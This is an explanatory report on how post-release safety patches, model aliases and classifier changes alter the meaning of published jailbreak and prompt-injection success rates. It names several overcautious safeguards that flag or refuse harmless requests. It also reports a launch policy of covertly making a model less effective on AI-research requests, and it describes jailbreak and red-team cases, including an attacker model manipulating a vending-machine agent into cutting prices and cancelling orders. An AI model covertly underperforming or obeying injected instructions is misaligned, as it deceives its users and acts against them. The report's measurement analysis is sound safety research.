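# Safety updates to language models after release, and what they do to published safety figures

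## What is a published safety figure, and what can change after it is published?

Companies that release large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test them for harmful behaviour and publish some of the results. Most of these results appear in a system card, a document that the developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI, for example, presents its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) as a detailed account of how it studied and reduced the risks of a family of three models.

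Abraham and Bucknall note in *Silent Updates* (2026) that regulators, researchers and businesses increasingly treat published safety figures as evidence of how a system behaves. But developers keep changing a system after its card is published. They adjust filters, rewrite instructions, retrain the model and move users to newer versions, often under the same public name.

### The attack success rate

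Many published safety figures take the form of an attack success rate: the share of attempts to obtain forbidden output or actions that succeed. The attempts may be jailbreaks, which are inputs that a user writes to make a model give help that it is meant to refuse. They may also be prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in a web page, email or file so that a model reading it turns away from its user's task. In either case the arithmetic is the same:

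attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

If testers attack a model 200 times and 12 attacks succeed, the attack success rate is 12 ÷ 200, or 6%. Some developers instead publish the defender success rate, the share of attacks that fail, which here is 94%.

The 6% figure is hard to dispute as a record of those 200 attempts. But readers usually also use it to estimate how the system would fare against untested attacks, or to compare the system with another model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such conclusions often lack support, because two rates with the same label can measure different things. Four choices determine what a rate means.

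The first is the attack set. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study by Chu and colleagues. Some asked for tips on using adult dating apps, or asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Models answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 prompts without any jailbreak, mostly because of which questions were chosen, and the earlier study counted those answers as successes.

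Testers must also decide how many attempts the attacker gets. An attacker who can try each request fifty times will succeed on more requests than one who can try each only once, so a success rate per attempt and a success rate over many attempts are different quantities.

A safety figure also depends on the judge, the person or model that decides whether a response counts as a successful attack. Judges make mistakes, and they make more of them on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model whose distinctive safe answers were often marked as harmful by two automated judges. In the example above, a judge who counted six more responses as harmful would raise the rate from 6% to 9%, with no change in the model.

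Finally, the system tested may differ from the one the public uses. For the jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company attacked the model without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect it in service. The same card includes a prompt injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, which used a version of Astra with safeguards switched on. Drawing on 1,810 attacks from its public attack contests, Gray Swan estimated that the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

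### The layers of a deployed system

"The system tested" covers more than a model. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that a public model name leads to a service, which the provider configures at the time of each request. The deployed system includes everything in that service that shapes an answer. The provider can change each of the following layers without renaming the service.

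| Layer | What it does | Examples of a change under the same name |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers that training produces and from which the model computes its answers | Further training; compression that makes the model cheaper to run |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that come before the user's message | New wording, or a new prohibition |
| Input and output classifiers | Separate filters that screen requests and answers and can block them | A new filter, or a lower threshold for blocking |
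| Routing | Sends each request to a particular model or server | A different model for some requests |
| Tools | Let the model search the web, read files or run programs | A new search tool, or narrower permissions |
| Serving software | Runs the model and selects each piece of text from its calculations | A new selection method, or a different numerical precision |

Two people using the same model name on the same day can therefore reach different systems. For example, Microsoft's Azure cloud applies a content filter by default to OpenAI models that OpenAI's own service for software developers does not apply, according to Abraham and Bucknall. A single setting can have a similar effect. The Chinese developer DeepSeek announced in its *Change Log* on 13 November 2026 that customers could switch on a safety check for the model name deepseek-flash. When the check is on, DeepSeek reviews both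 the input and the output, and returns a refusal marker if it finds a risk. Results from a test with the check off would not describe a service that has it on.

How much a change affects a published figure depends on which layers the testers included. OpenAI writes that its production classifiers make jailbreaks much more difficult. If it improved those classifiers, its jailbreak figures for the model alone would remain correct but would understate users' protection. The Gray Swan figure would go out of date, because that test included safeguards.

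### Snapshots and aliases

Providers offer some stability, mainly to businesses that use a model through an API, the interface through which other software sends the model requests. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier. OpenAI explains on its page for the model *Chat Latest* that snapshots let customers lock in a version so that performance and behaviour stay consistent. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot whenever it chooses.

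Chat Latest is an alias, and its page lists no dated version that a customer could keep using. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company updated the snapshot behind the name on 6 August and 7 October 2026. On 24 November, it announced another update and said that more would follow regularly.

A model's name does not always show whether it is an alias or a snapshot, and Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* warns customers about this. The name claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that model, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic changed its naming scheme between the two.

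The best-documented case of a moving alias is deepseek-chat. DeepSeek recorded ten releases under that name between 17 May 2024 and 1 December 2025, from a version of DeepSeek-V2 through V2.5, V3 and V3.1 to V3.2. Some versions lasted for months, but one from September 2025 lasted a week. In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the name to another model, V4-Flash, and scheduled the name's retirement for July. A customer's software could have kept sending requests to deepseek-chat throughout, with no change to the name in its code.

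An attack success rate measured on deepseek-chat in June 2024 is for an older model than the one the name referred to by September. DeepSeek's entries for the ten releases would not help to update the figure. Many include scores for mathematics, coding or following instructions, but none includes an attack success rate.

A snapshot solves only part of this problem. Anthropic promises that the weights behind a model identifier stay fixed, but says that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the rules for choosing among possible next words) can change. It describes the resulting differences in behaviour as occasional and minor, which may well be true for ordinary use. But an attack success rate depends on how the system responds to unusual inputs, and safety classifiers are built to treat some of those inputs differently, so a change that most customers never notice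 could still change the rate substantially.

Ristea and Mavroudis looked for signs of such changes at OpenAI. From March to May 2026, they collected 69,600 responses from six model names, four of them dated snapshots, keeping the prompt, the account and all settings the same. They recorded the code that OpenAI attaches to each response to identify the configuration that produced it. Even the steadiest snapshot returned 37 different codes, and its most common code appeared on only 18.8% of responses. This is good evidence that the serving setup varies under a fixed name, but weak evidence about safety, because OpenAI does not document precisely what the code covers, and configurations with different codes may answer alike.

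### Safety patches and silent updates

A safety patch is a change that a developer makes to a deployed system to stop a known kind of harmful output or attack. It is defined by its purpose, so it can be a change to any layer of the system, such as training the weights further, adding a sentence to the system prompt, or using a stricter classifier.

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience without corresponding public disclosure. In their Silent Updates Scorecard, which rates providers on this kind of disclosure, they apply a stricter test that requires the disclosure to link the change to a named version and an effective date. The ten deepseek-chat releases were not silent by that test, because DeepSeek published a version and a date for each. A general warning that classifiers may change would not pass, because it doesn't link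 any particular change to a date.

Some unannounced updates are not meant to stop attacks. In April 2025, one such training update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively agreeable. OpenAI reversed it within four days and later explained the cause, as Ristea and Mavroudis recount, but the model was still called GPT-4o throughout. Researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

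The details of a patch also matter to regulators. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, could generate sexualised images of minors, and the European Commission opened proceedings. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed as the fix. A regulator in that position may see that the images have stopped but not know which system it has investigated.

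### One name, different kinds of change

Anyone comparing safety figures over time has to distinguish between a patched system, a new snapshot and a successor model, and the name alone is not a reliable way to tell them apart.

In a patched system with the same snapshot, the weights stay the same but something around them changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes this practice in general terms: after launch, the company keeps monitoring categories of harmful content and adjusts safeguards as appropriate. After such a patch, old results for the model alone are still valid, but the whole system has to be tested again.

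A new snapshot of the same model has new weights, so every earlier result may no longer hold, even if the developer presents the change as small. On 31 July 2026, DeepSeek replaced the preview version behind the name deepseek-v4-flash. It kept the architecture and size the same and redid only the post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds to requests. Post-training is also a stage at which developers teach models to refuse harmful requests, so redoing it can change the attack success rate even when the architecture stays the same.

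Old and new snapshots can be in service at the same time. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on 6 August 2026, its coding product Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July version. OpenAI called the versions "July" and "August" in its system card to tell them apart. To be complete, a statement about the safety of "GPT-5.6 Sol" that month had to specify the product and the date.

A successor is a different model, and few people would expect its predecessor's results to carry over, but users may not realise that they are using a successor. On 10 September 2026 DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, the first of a new architecture family, and retired V4 Flash. It temporarily sent requests for deepseek-v4-flash to the new model so that customers' software would keep working. In less than five months, requests using that name had gone to a preview, a retrained snapshot and a successor.

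Conventional software mostly avoids this problem because a public notice of a security flaw lists the affected versions, and anyone can check whether a copy of the program is affected. For hosted AI systems, Ristea and Mavroudis divide a safety claim into two assertions. The first is that some configuration was tested and showed a certain property. The second is that people who later use the system under the same name reach that configuration. The first can be true even if the second is false or nobody outside the company can verify it.

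A developer measures a safety figure once, on one configuration, and the system keeps changing afterward. OpenAI notes in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* that the values it published when it launched earlier models reflect the versions it evaluated at that time. How much people can still learn from a figure about the system in use depends on what the developer has changed since, how much those changes affect the result, and whether outsiders can find out.

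## How do developers patch a model that is already in use?

A safety patch usually begins when somebody finds a way past a safeguard and reports it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one such report and the fix that followed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon got around its safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, after learning of the report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. It could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone.

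Anthropic then tested the technique and concluded that it would help an attacker very little. Less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The figure covers only that technique, and Anthropic does not say how many attempts it is based on. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. However, the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

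### From report to retest

Developers learn about flaws in their models from outside testers and from their own monitoring. OpenAI gave four private organisations of red-teamers, people who attack a system so that its developer can fix it, access to GPT-5.6 before its release, and says that outside testing continues while the model is in use. Government institutes also test models. OpenAI describes the UK AI Security Institute's testing of the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 as an ongoing collaboration that was not tied to any one launch. Independent researchers can report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 to Anthropic through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Developers also monitor their own traffic. OpenAI, for example, runs automated systems that look across several conversations for unsafe patterns that can't be seen in a single message.

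The developer then reproduces the attack and judges how serious it is. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's testers first checked whether a jailbreak worked on several different forbidden requests, and then tried it on longer cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic has proposed four criteria, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
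- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to use
- how easily other people could find it

Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. It makes no such promise for minor ones, so some known jailbreaks may go unfixed for a while.

After making a fix, the developer needs to check that old attacks still fail. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company ran regression tests on Astra to make sure its safeguards still covered every jailbreak from earlier testing periods. The developer also needs to check that harmless requests still get an answer, since a model that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero.

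OpenAI publishes biology results for both unsafe answers and needless refusals. GPT-5.4 avoided an unsafe answer on 96.1% of the most dangerous prompts in the test set, but it handled only 69.6% of harmless prompts without a needless refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.3% and 98.9% on the same measures. OpenAI accepted slightly more unsafe answers and removed nearly all of the needless refusals. These are different models, but a patch to a single model can also reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

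The last step is to release the new version and attack it again. This sounds simple, but it went wrong with GPT-5.5.

### Where to make the change

Before this testing, the developer has to decide which layer of the deployed system to change. The choice affects how quickly the fix arrives, whom it protects and what side effects it has.

| Remedy | Speed | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain a classifier | Weeks or less | All traffic that the classifier screens, but mainly attacks similar to its training examples | More false alarms on harmless requests |
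| Train the model further | Usually slower, because the developer must produce and test a new version | Every product that moves to the new version | Possible changes in unrelated behaviour; old test results go out of date |
| Edit the system prompt | Fast, because it needs no training | Products whose standing instructions the developer controls | The model may become too cautious |
| Route requests to another model | Fast, if a classifier already picks out the requests | Only the requests that the classifier flags | Weaker answers, including to some harmless questions |
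| Restrict accounts | Fast when automatic, slower when staff review the case | Only the accounts concerned; the attack may still work for others | Legitimate users can lose access |

Developers often combine these methods. Anthropic's patch for Fable 5 used a retrained classifier to detect the requests, then routed them to Opus 4.8.

### Retraining a classifier

Retraining a large model is expensive and slow, so its safety training can lag months behind the latest jailbreaks. A separate classifier that detects jailbreaks is much easier to update. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much frequent updates help. The researchers collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023 and ran a detector on them in date order, to simulate use in a real service.

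One detector was trained on one month of data and then left unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, because users had switched to jailbreaks that looked different from those in its training data.

Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week on its own labels. The detector classified new prompts as jailbreaks or harmless queries, and the researchers added them to the training set with those labels. No human labelled any prompts after the first month. Weekly retraining reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, at a false positive rate of 0.1% (1 in 1,000 harmless queries wrongly flagged). The detector did as well as one retrained weekly with human labels for every earlier prompt.

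Retraining a detector each week on its own labels works only while jailbreaks change gradually. If an attack looks completely new, the detector may label it harmless and then be trained on that error. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second tool, which checks whether a suspicious prompt can make a model answer questions already known to be harmful. At a false positive rate of 1%, this tool missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the weekly detector, but it caught some unfamiliar attacks that the detector had missed. They suggest using it to alert human analysts, because it raises too many false alarms for automatic retraining.

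The study is good evidence that a lightweight weekly update can keep up with jailbreaks that circulate among users, but much weaker evidence that it can stop a determined attacker. The jailbreaks were handwritten prompts from 2023, each contained in a single message. The researchers also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to get around it, whereas someone attacking a live service can keep changing a prompt until it gets through.

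A developer can also change how readily a classifier blocks requests. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a small bypass may reach only these requests. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had announced in May that he was joining Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Fortune, 2026).

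Two months later, Anthropic loosened part of the system. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced the number of times a biology question sent users to a less capable model by about 85% in the company's own tests. The update changed a safeguard but wasn't a safety patch, because it was meant to let more harmless requests through. The 85% figure measures only the drop in these switches, so it doesn't show whether attacks became more likely to succeed.

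OpenAI likewise said before Astra's release that it expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. If a company tests its safeguards at their strictest and later relaxes them, the launch figure may overstate the later protection. But a better classifier can let more harmless requests through without missing more attacks.

Some classifiers also depend on the model they protect. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal calculations while it writes. If they detect a pattern that suggests harmful content, the system pauses the answer while another check decides whether to block it. These patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train separate classifiers for each one. On a set of examples chosen to be difficult, the full monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of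 high-risk cybersecurity cases.

### Training the model against new attacks

Sometimes a developer wants the model itself to resist an attack, so that protection does not depend on a filter detecting it. OpenAI took this approach with the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser, which can read web pages, click and type on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model to look for prompt injections by rewarding it when an attack succeeded. This attacker could test an attack on a simulated copy of the agent, read the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the attack before finalizing it. That gave it an advantage over outside attackers, who cannot see the agent's reasoning.

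The attacker found a new class of successful injections, including some that led the agent through tens or even hundreds of harmful steps. OpenAI then trained the agent to ignore such instructions, released the new version to all Atlas users in December 2025 or shortly before, and strengthened the safeguards around the model. OpenAI says that attacks found this way also help it improve monitoring and the safety instructions in the model's context, and that it can feed techniques it sees real attackers using into the same process. It gives no attack success rate from before or after the update, so readers cannot tell how much the patch helped.

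OpenAI later used a larger version of this method to strengthen models before release. *GPT-Red* (2026) introduced an attacker of the same name, which OpenAI trained alongside a group of defender models. GPT-Red earned a reward for each successful attack. The defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack and still finishing their original task, which discouraged them from simply refusing to work. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger attacks.

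GPT-Red became much better at prompt injection than people were. OpenAI recreated an earlier prompt injection contest and tested attacks on GPT-5.1 in scenarios that GPT-Red had not seen in training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13%. A safety figure based only on the human attempts would have made GPT-5.1 look far safer than one based on GPT-Red's.

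GPT-Red can find flaws in systems already in use. It attacked an AI agent that was running a vending machine in OpenAI's office, first in simulation and then on the real machine. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item, order a new item and offer it for far less than it was worth, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the flaws, and new safeguards were still being tested when it published the results.

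OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. An early version of GPT-Red discovered one class of these attacks, which succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and succeeds less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also checked for needless refusals and lost abilities, and says the model's normal capabilities did not suffer.

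These large improvements came with a new model, GPT-5.6, so a customer who stayed on GPT-5.1 would not benefit from them. The 0.05% figure also measures resistance to an attacker whose attacks were part of the model's training, which is an easier test than an unfamiliar attacker. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that GPT-Red is poor at attacks that develop over several exchanges and has limited ability with injections hidden in images.

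### Instructions, routing and account restrictions

A developer can change a system prompt without retraining the model. OpenAI uses the system prompt for a policy on when a model operating a computer should get the user's confirmation, for example before a payment. OpenAI says one advantage is that it can update this policy quickly if it finds a problem. Businesses using the API can adapt the policy to their own software, so the same model may need confirmation for an action in one product but not in another.

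Cautious instructions can also make a model less useful. OpenAI gave earlier models extra instructions to stop them from overwriting users' work, but it trained this behaviour into GPT-5.6 because it wanted the model to act more independently. On a test of avoiding overwrites, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88. Both scored 0.44 on a stricter measure that also required completing the task correctly.

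Routing leaves the original model unchanged and sends some requests to another model. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. In both cases, a user whose harmless request triggers the filter still gets an answer, though possibly a worse one.

Telling the user about a safeguard also matters for testing. At launch, Anthropic's policy was to detect requests aimed at developing frontier language models and make Fable 5 less effective on them without telling the user. A researcher testing the model could therefore have mistaken a safeguard for a lack of ability. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised for the policy and said it would make these safeguards visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers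 Using Claude*).

Developers can restrict an attacker's account rather than block a particular attack. When an account reaches a certain level of risk, OpenAI may review it automatically and sometimes by hand. It can then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, ask the user to apply for a trusted access programme, or ban the user. Businesses that serve many people through one API account can attach an identifier to each person's traffic, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off everyone else. OpenAI admits that these restrictions are imprecise and may affect people doing legitimate security work.

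For Astra, OpenAI went further and made the model itself refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher risk. The attack success rate can therefore vary between accounts on the same day. After a week of attacking the system from one account, a tester may face stricter safeguards than an ordinary user does.

### GPT-5.5: a fix that the institute could not verify

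The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards around the model's launch in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the institute found a universal jailbreak that produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had provided. It also worked when the model acted as an agent over several turns. Experts needed six hours to develop the jailbreak.

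OpenAI then made several updates to its safeguards. The institute should have been able to repeat its attack on the final configuration, but it could not verify whether the updates worked. OpenAI attributes this to "a configuration issue in the version provided", a phrase that does not identify the fault or who caused it.

Other evidence about the launch version comes from separate campaigns in which outside red-teamers tested a series of configurations for OpenAI. OpenAI says the final configuration blocked every high-severity cyber jailbreak it had verified from those campaigns. This makes it more likely that the updates improved the safeguards, but it does not show that they stopped the institute's jailbreak. The card's only independent result on that jailbreak is the original one, in which it worked on every query, so readers have to rely on OpenAI's account of the repair.

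### GPT-5.6: new jailbreaks in every round

OpenAI and two other groups tested the safeguards of GPT-5.6 before its release in July 2026, and OpenAI changed the system in response to each group's tests. OpenAI searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100, a chip widely used for AI.

OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the blocking safeguards switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks when jailbroken and 83.6% when not. A jailbreak that weakens the model's abilities this little is more useful to an attacker. With the safeguards on, the attacker could complete 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI made further changes, the rate for this attack fell to 0%.

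The four private red-teaming organisations started work on 3 June and continued for more than a month. They looked mainly for universal jailbreaks in biology and cybersecurity, while OpenAI adjusted its policies and safeguards as their findings came in. OpenAI says it mitigated all of the findings before launch, but does not say how many there were or how often the attacks succeeded.

Over several rounds, the UK AI Security Institute reported jailbreaks to OpenAI and then tested the improved system. It found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round, and developing one often took only hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. The model appeared to keep its abilities on public tests of offensive cybersecurity.

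Those hours are a poor estimate of how long an ordinary attacker would need. OpenAI gave the institute the exact wording of its policies, its safety monitor's reasoning and immediate feedback on how the classifiers labelled each attempt, none of which an outsider would have. But the institute was also attacking a system that OpenAI had just repaired, and it still found new universal jailbreaks despite the earlier repairs.

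OpenAI is more guarded about the institute's results than about those of the private organisations. It says that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks the institute reported, and that the institute expects further testing to uncover similar ones. It gives no attack success rate for the institute's jailbreaks, before or after the fixes. The 0% in the card is for a jailbreak that OpenAI found and fixed itself.

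## How far have measured results moved after release?

OpenAI measured the effect of a fix to GPT-5.6 by running the same attack before and after the fix. Outsiders can rarely do this with a model already in service. Most of what they know about later changes comes from researchers who repeated a test months, or sometimes days, after the first run. The largest fall in an average attack success rate in these studies was 58 percentage points, on GPT-3.5 in 2023. Other rates hardly moved, and some changes made models less safe.

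Researchers can learn different things from repeating a test, depending on what they keep the same. Comparing two dated snapshots shows how the versions differ, but not which one most customers were using. Testing the same model name repeatedly tracks what customers received, but the researchers may not know how the underlying model changed. Developers know what they changed, but they choose which results to publish.

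### Dated snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In 2023, OpenAI kept older snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 available for a while after it released newer ones, so researchers could put the same questions to both. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of each model on 100 sensitive questions that a model should decline to answer directly. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8%.

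The researchers then added a jailbreak that was circulating online. GPT-4 gave direct answers to 78% of the questions in March but only 31% in June. GPT-3.5 answered 100% in March and 96% in June. The same company released new snapshots of both models over those three months, but only GPT-4 became much more resistant to this jailbreak.

Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. Chen, Zaharia and Zou also measured how often the same version gave a different answer when they repeated a question, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) quotes their results as 2.8% and 7.0%. GPT-3.5's rise from 2% to 8% is only six more answers out of 100, so it is weak evidence that the model got worse. GPT-4's fall of 47 points under the jailbreak is far too large to be due to chance.

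In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) followed GPT-3.5 until November 2023. They collected 1,405 jailbreaks shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites, and chose 55 to represent the 11 main groups of similar prompts. They tried each one five times with each of 390 forbidden questions, for a total of 107,250 attempts.

The average attack success rate was 68.5% on the March snapshot, 67.1% on the June snapshot and 10.3% on the November snapshot. Thirty-nine of the 55 jailbreaks worked less than 10% of the time on the November snapshot, including some that had been among the most effective.

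Without a jailbreak, each of the model's three snapshots answered about 41% of the questions. That rate is high partly because the questions cover very different topics. The March snapshot answered 97% of the questions about political lobbying but only 5% of those about illegal activity. Anyone who tested only direct questions would have concluded that nothing changed between March and November.

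Shen and colleagues also added harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, to the jailbreaks that had stopped working. The November snapshot still refused, apparently because of the jailbreak itself. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added a safeguard against jailbreaks without disclosing it. This fits the results well, but the test does not show whether the safeguard was a separate filter or further training of the model.

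The safeguard still missed some jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues tested another 129 from smaller groups. The average success rate fell from 64.4% in March to 16.2% in November, but three jailbreaks still worked more than 80% of the time. Rewording the most effective of the original 55 jailbreaks raised its success rate on the November snapshot from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%.

Takemoto (2024), in *All in How You Ask for It*, tested the same three snapshots with the same 390 questions. He took jailbreaks from the collection that Shen and colleagues had made, but he also used a program that wrote new prompts for each snapshot and revised them when they failed. The two studies produced these attack success rates for GPT-3.5:

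| Snapshot (2023) | Shen: no jailbreak | Shen: average of 55 jailbreaks | Shen: most effective jailbreak | Takemoto: any of 24 jailbreaks | Takemoto: newly written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 77.2% | Above 80% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 66.1% | Above 80% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 51.3% | 81.0% |

Shen and colleagues measured a relative fall of 85% in the success rate of existing jailbreaks between March and November, while Takemoto measured a fall of about a third. Much of this gap probably comes from how they counted successes. Shen and colleagues averaged over every attempt, whereas Takemoto tried 24 jailbreaks on each question and recorded a success if at least one worked. A patch that stops most jailbreaks on a list sharply lowers the average, but an attacker who tries the whole list needs only one that still works.

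The judges probably differed too. Takemoto asked the November snapshot each question up to 25 times without a jailbreak, and counted a question as a success if any attempt got a direct answer. This gave 34.4%, which is lower than the 41.6% that Shen and colleagues found as an average over single attempts. If both judges had applied the same standard, the rate over 25 attempts should have been at least as high as the single-attempt average. The fall within each study is therefore more reliable than a comparison between the two.

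Takemoto's newly written prompts lost almost no effectiveness. On the November snapshot they succeeded on 81.0% of questions, and a successful attack took 4.1 attempts on average. Measured safety improved clearly over those eight months when tested with a fixed list of attacks (a static evaluation), but hardly at all when the attacker could adjust to the model's answers (an adaptive evaluation).

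Newer snapshots can also be weaker than older ones. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu et al., 2023), later extended to GPT-4o, scored successive versions of OpenAI's models on their resistance to jailbreaks. Among the GPT-3.5 snapshots, the one from November 2023 was the most resistant, ahead of both the June 2023 snapshot and the newer one from January 2024.

GPT-4's November snapshot scored higher than its June snapshot on a main measure of jailbreak resistance, and the November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o resisted jailbreaks better than earlier GPT-4o versions. Liu and colleagues describe a trade-off between jailbreak resistance and performance on their classification tests. This might explain why resistance sometimes falls, because developers can unintentionally weaken one ability while improving another.

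Results also move in both directions between successive models. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested eight releases, in two phases, with requests that could lead to harmful answers. The newer GPT and Claude models refused far less often than their predecessors, while Alibaba's newer Qwen model refused somewhat more. These were successors rather than patched versions, and a model that refuses less may be answering more harmless requests. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that each release is more cautious than the last.

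### The same name, tested again

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a range of jailbreak methods every two weeks on OpenAI's aliases for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, testing what customers received when they used those aliases. Their study, *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, was later retitled *JailbreakRadar*.

The tests used the 160 questions that Chouldechova and colleagues later criticised because some were harmless. That flaw matters less for measuring changes in the rate, because every run uses the same questions. GPT-4 judged the responses, and its judgments matched those of human annotators on about 95% of a sample of 640.

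Around 16 February 2024, every jailbreak method but one became less successful on GPT-3.5. Jailbreaks written by people lost most of their effect, as did most methods that disguise a request. Three automated methods that keep producing new prompts stayed relatively stable. This resembles Takemoto's result from a few months earlier, when new jailbreaks still worked after old ones had stopped working.

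The drop in the GPT-3.5 results coincided with a change of snapshot. The GPT-3.5 alias pointed to the June 2023 snapshot until 16 February, when OpenAI moved it to the January 2024 one. The GPT-4 alias kept pointing to its June 2023 snapshot, and Chu and colleagues saw only minor declines in two of the attacks on it. GPT-4 is a rough control, because a change in the judge or the questions should have lowered its results as well. The new snapshot therefore very probably caused the drop, although Chu and colleagues could not tell whether OpenAI had trained it specifically to resist these attacks.

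The plain GPT-3.5 alias also skipped the November snapshot, on which Shen and colleagues had measured an attack success rate of 10.3%. Over the winter the alias still pointed to the June version, on which the same attacks succeeded 67.1% of the time. In February it switched to the January version, which Liu and colleagues found weaker than the November one. The 10.3% figure was accurate and was the best safety result for GPT-3.5 in 2023, but customers who used the alias never received the November version by default.

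*Speak Out of Turn* (2024), a study of Google's Gemini Pro from the same month, provides weaker evidence of a rapid patch. It recorded jailbreaks that worked through the API on 14 February. By 21 February, Gemini's web version blocked some of them and also refused some harmless requests for romantic descriptions. The paper suggests that Google staff had noticed the problem. But the API and the web version may already have had different filters on 14 February.

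#### When the snapshot stays the same

Several recent studies found that the same dated snapshot behaved differently when retested. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) gave OpenAI's models moral dilemmas to check an earlier study. The refusal rate for an identical prompt changed markedly between collection dates, and some results for a single fixed version moved by more than 10 percentage points within days. The author suggests that OpenAI changed its safety filters or another part of the service outside the model's weights.

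*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared answers from a fixed model version in June and August. By August, the model had begun refusing two questions about veterinary matters. One measure of its bias halved while a closely related one did not change, so an overall score could have hidden the shift. The model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June and in every run in August, though the August figure comes from the closest setup that still worked. Two new refusals are weak evidence about safety in general, but they show that a fixed version can start to refuse requests it used to answer.

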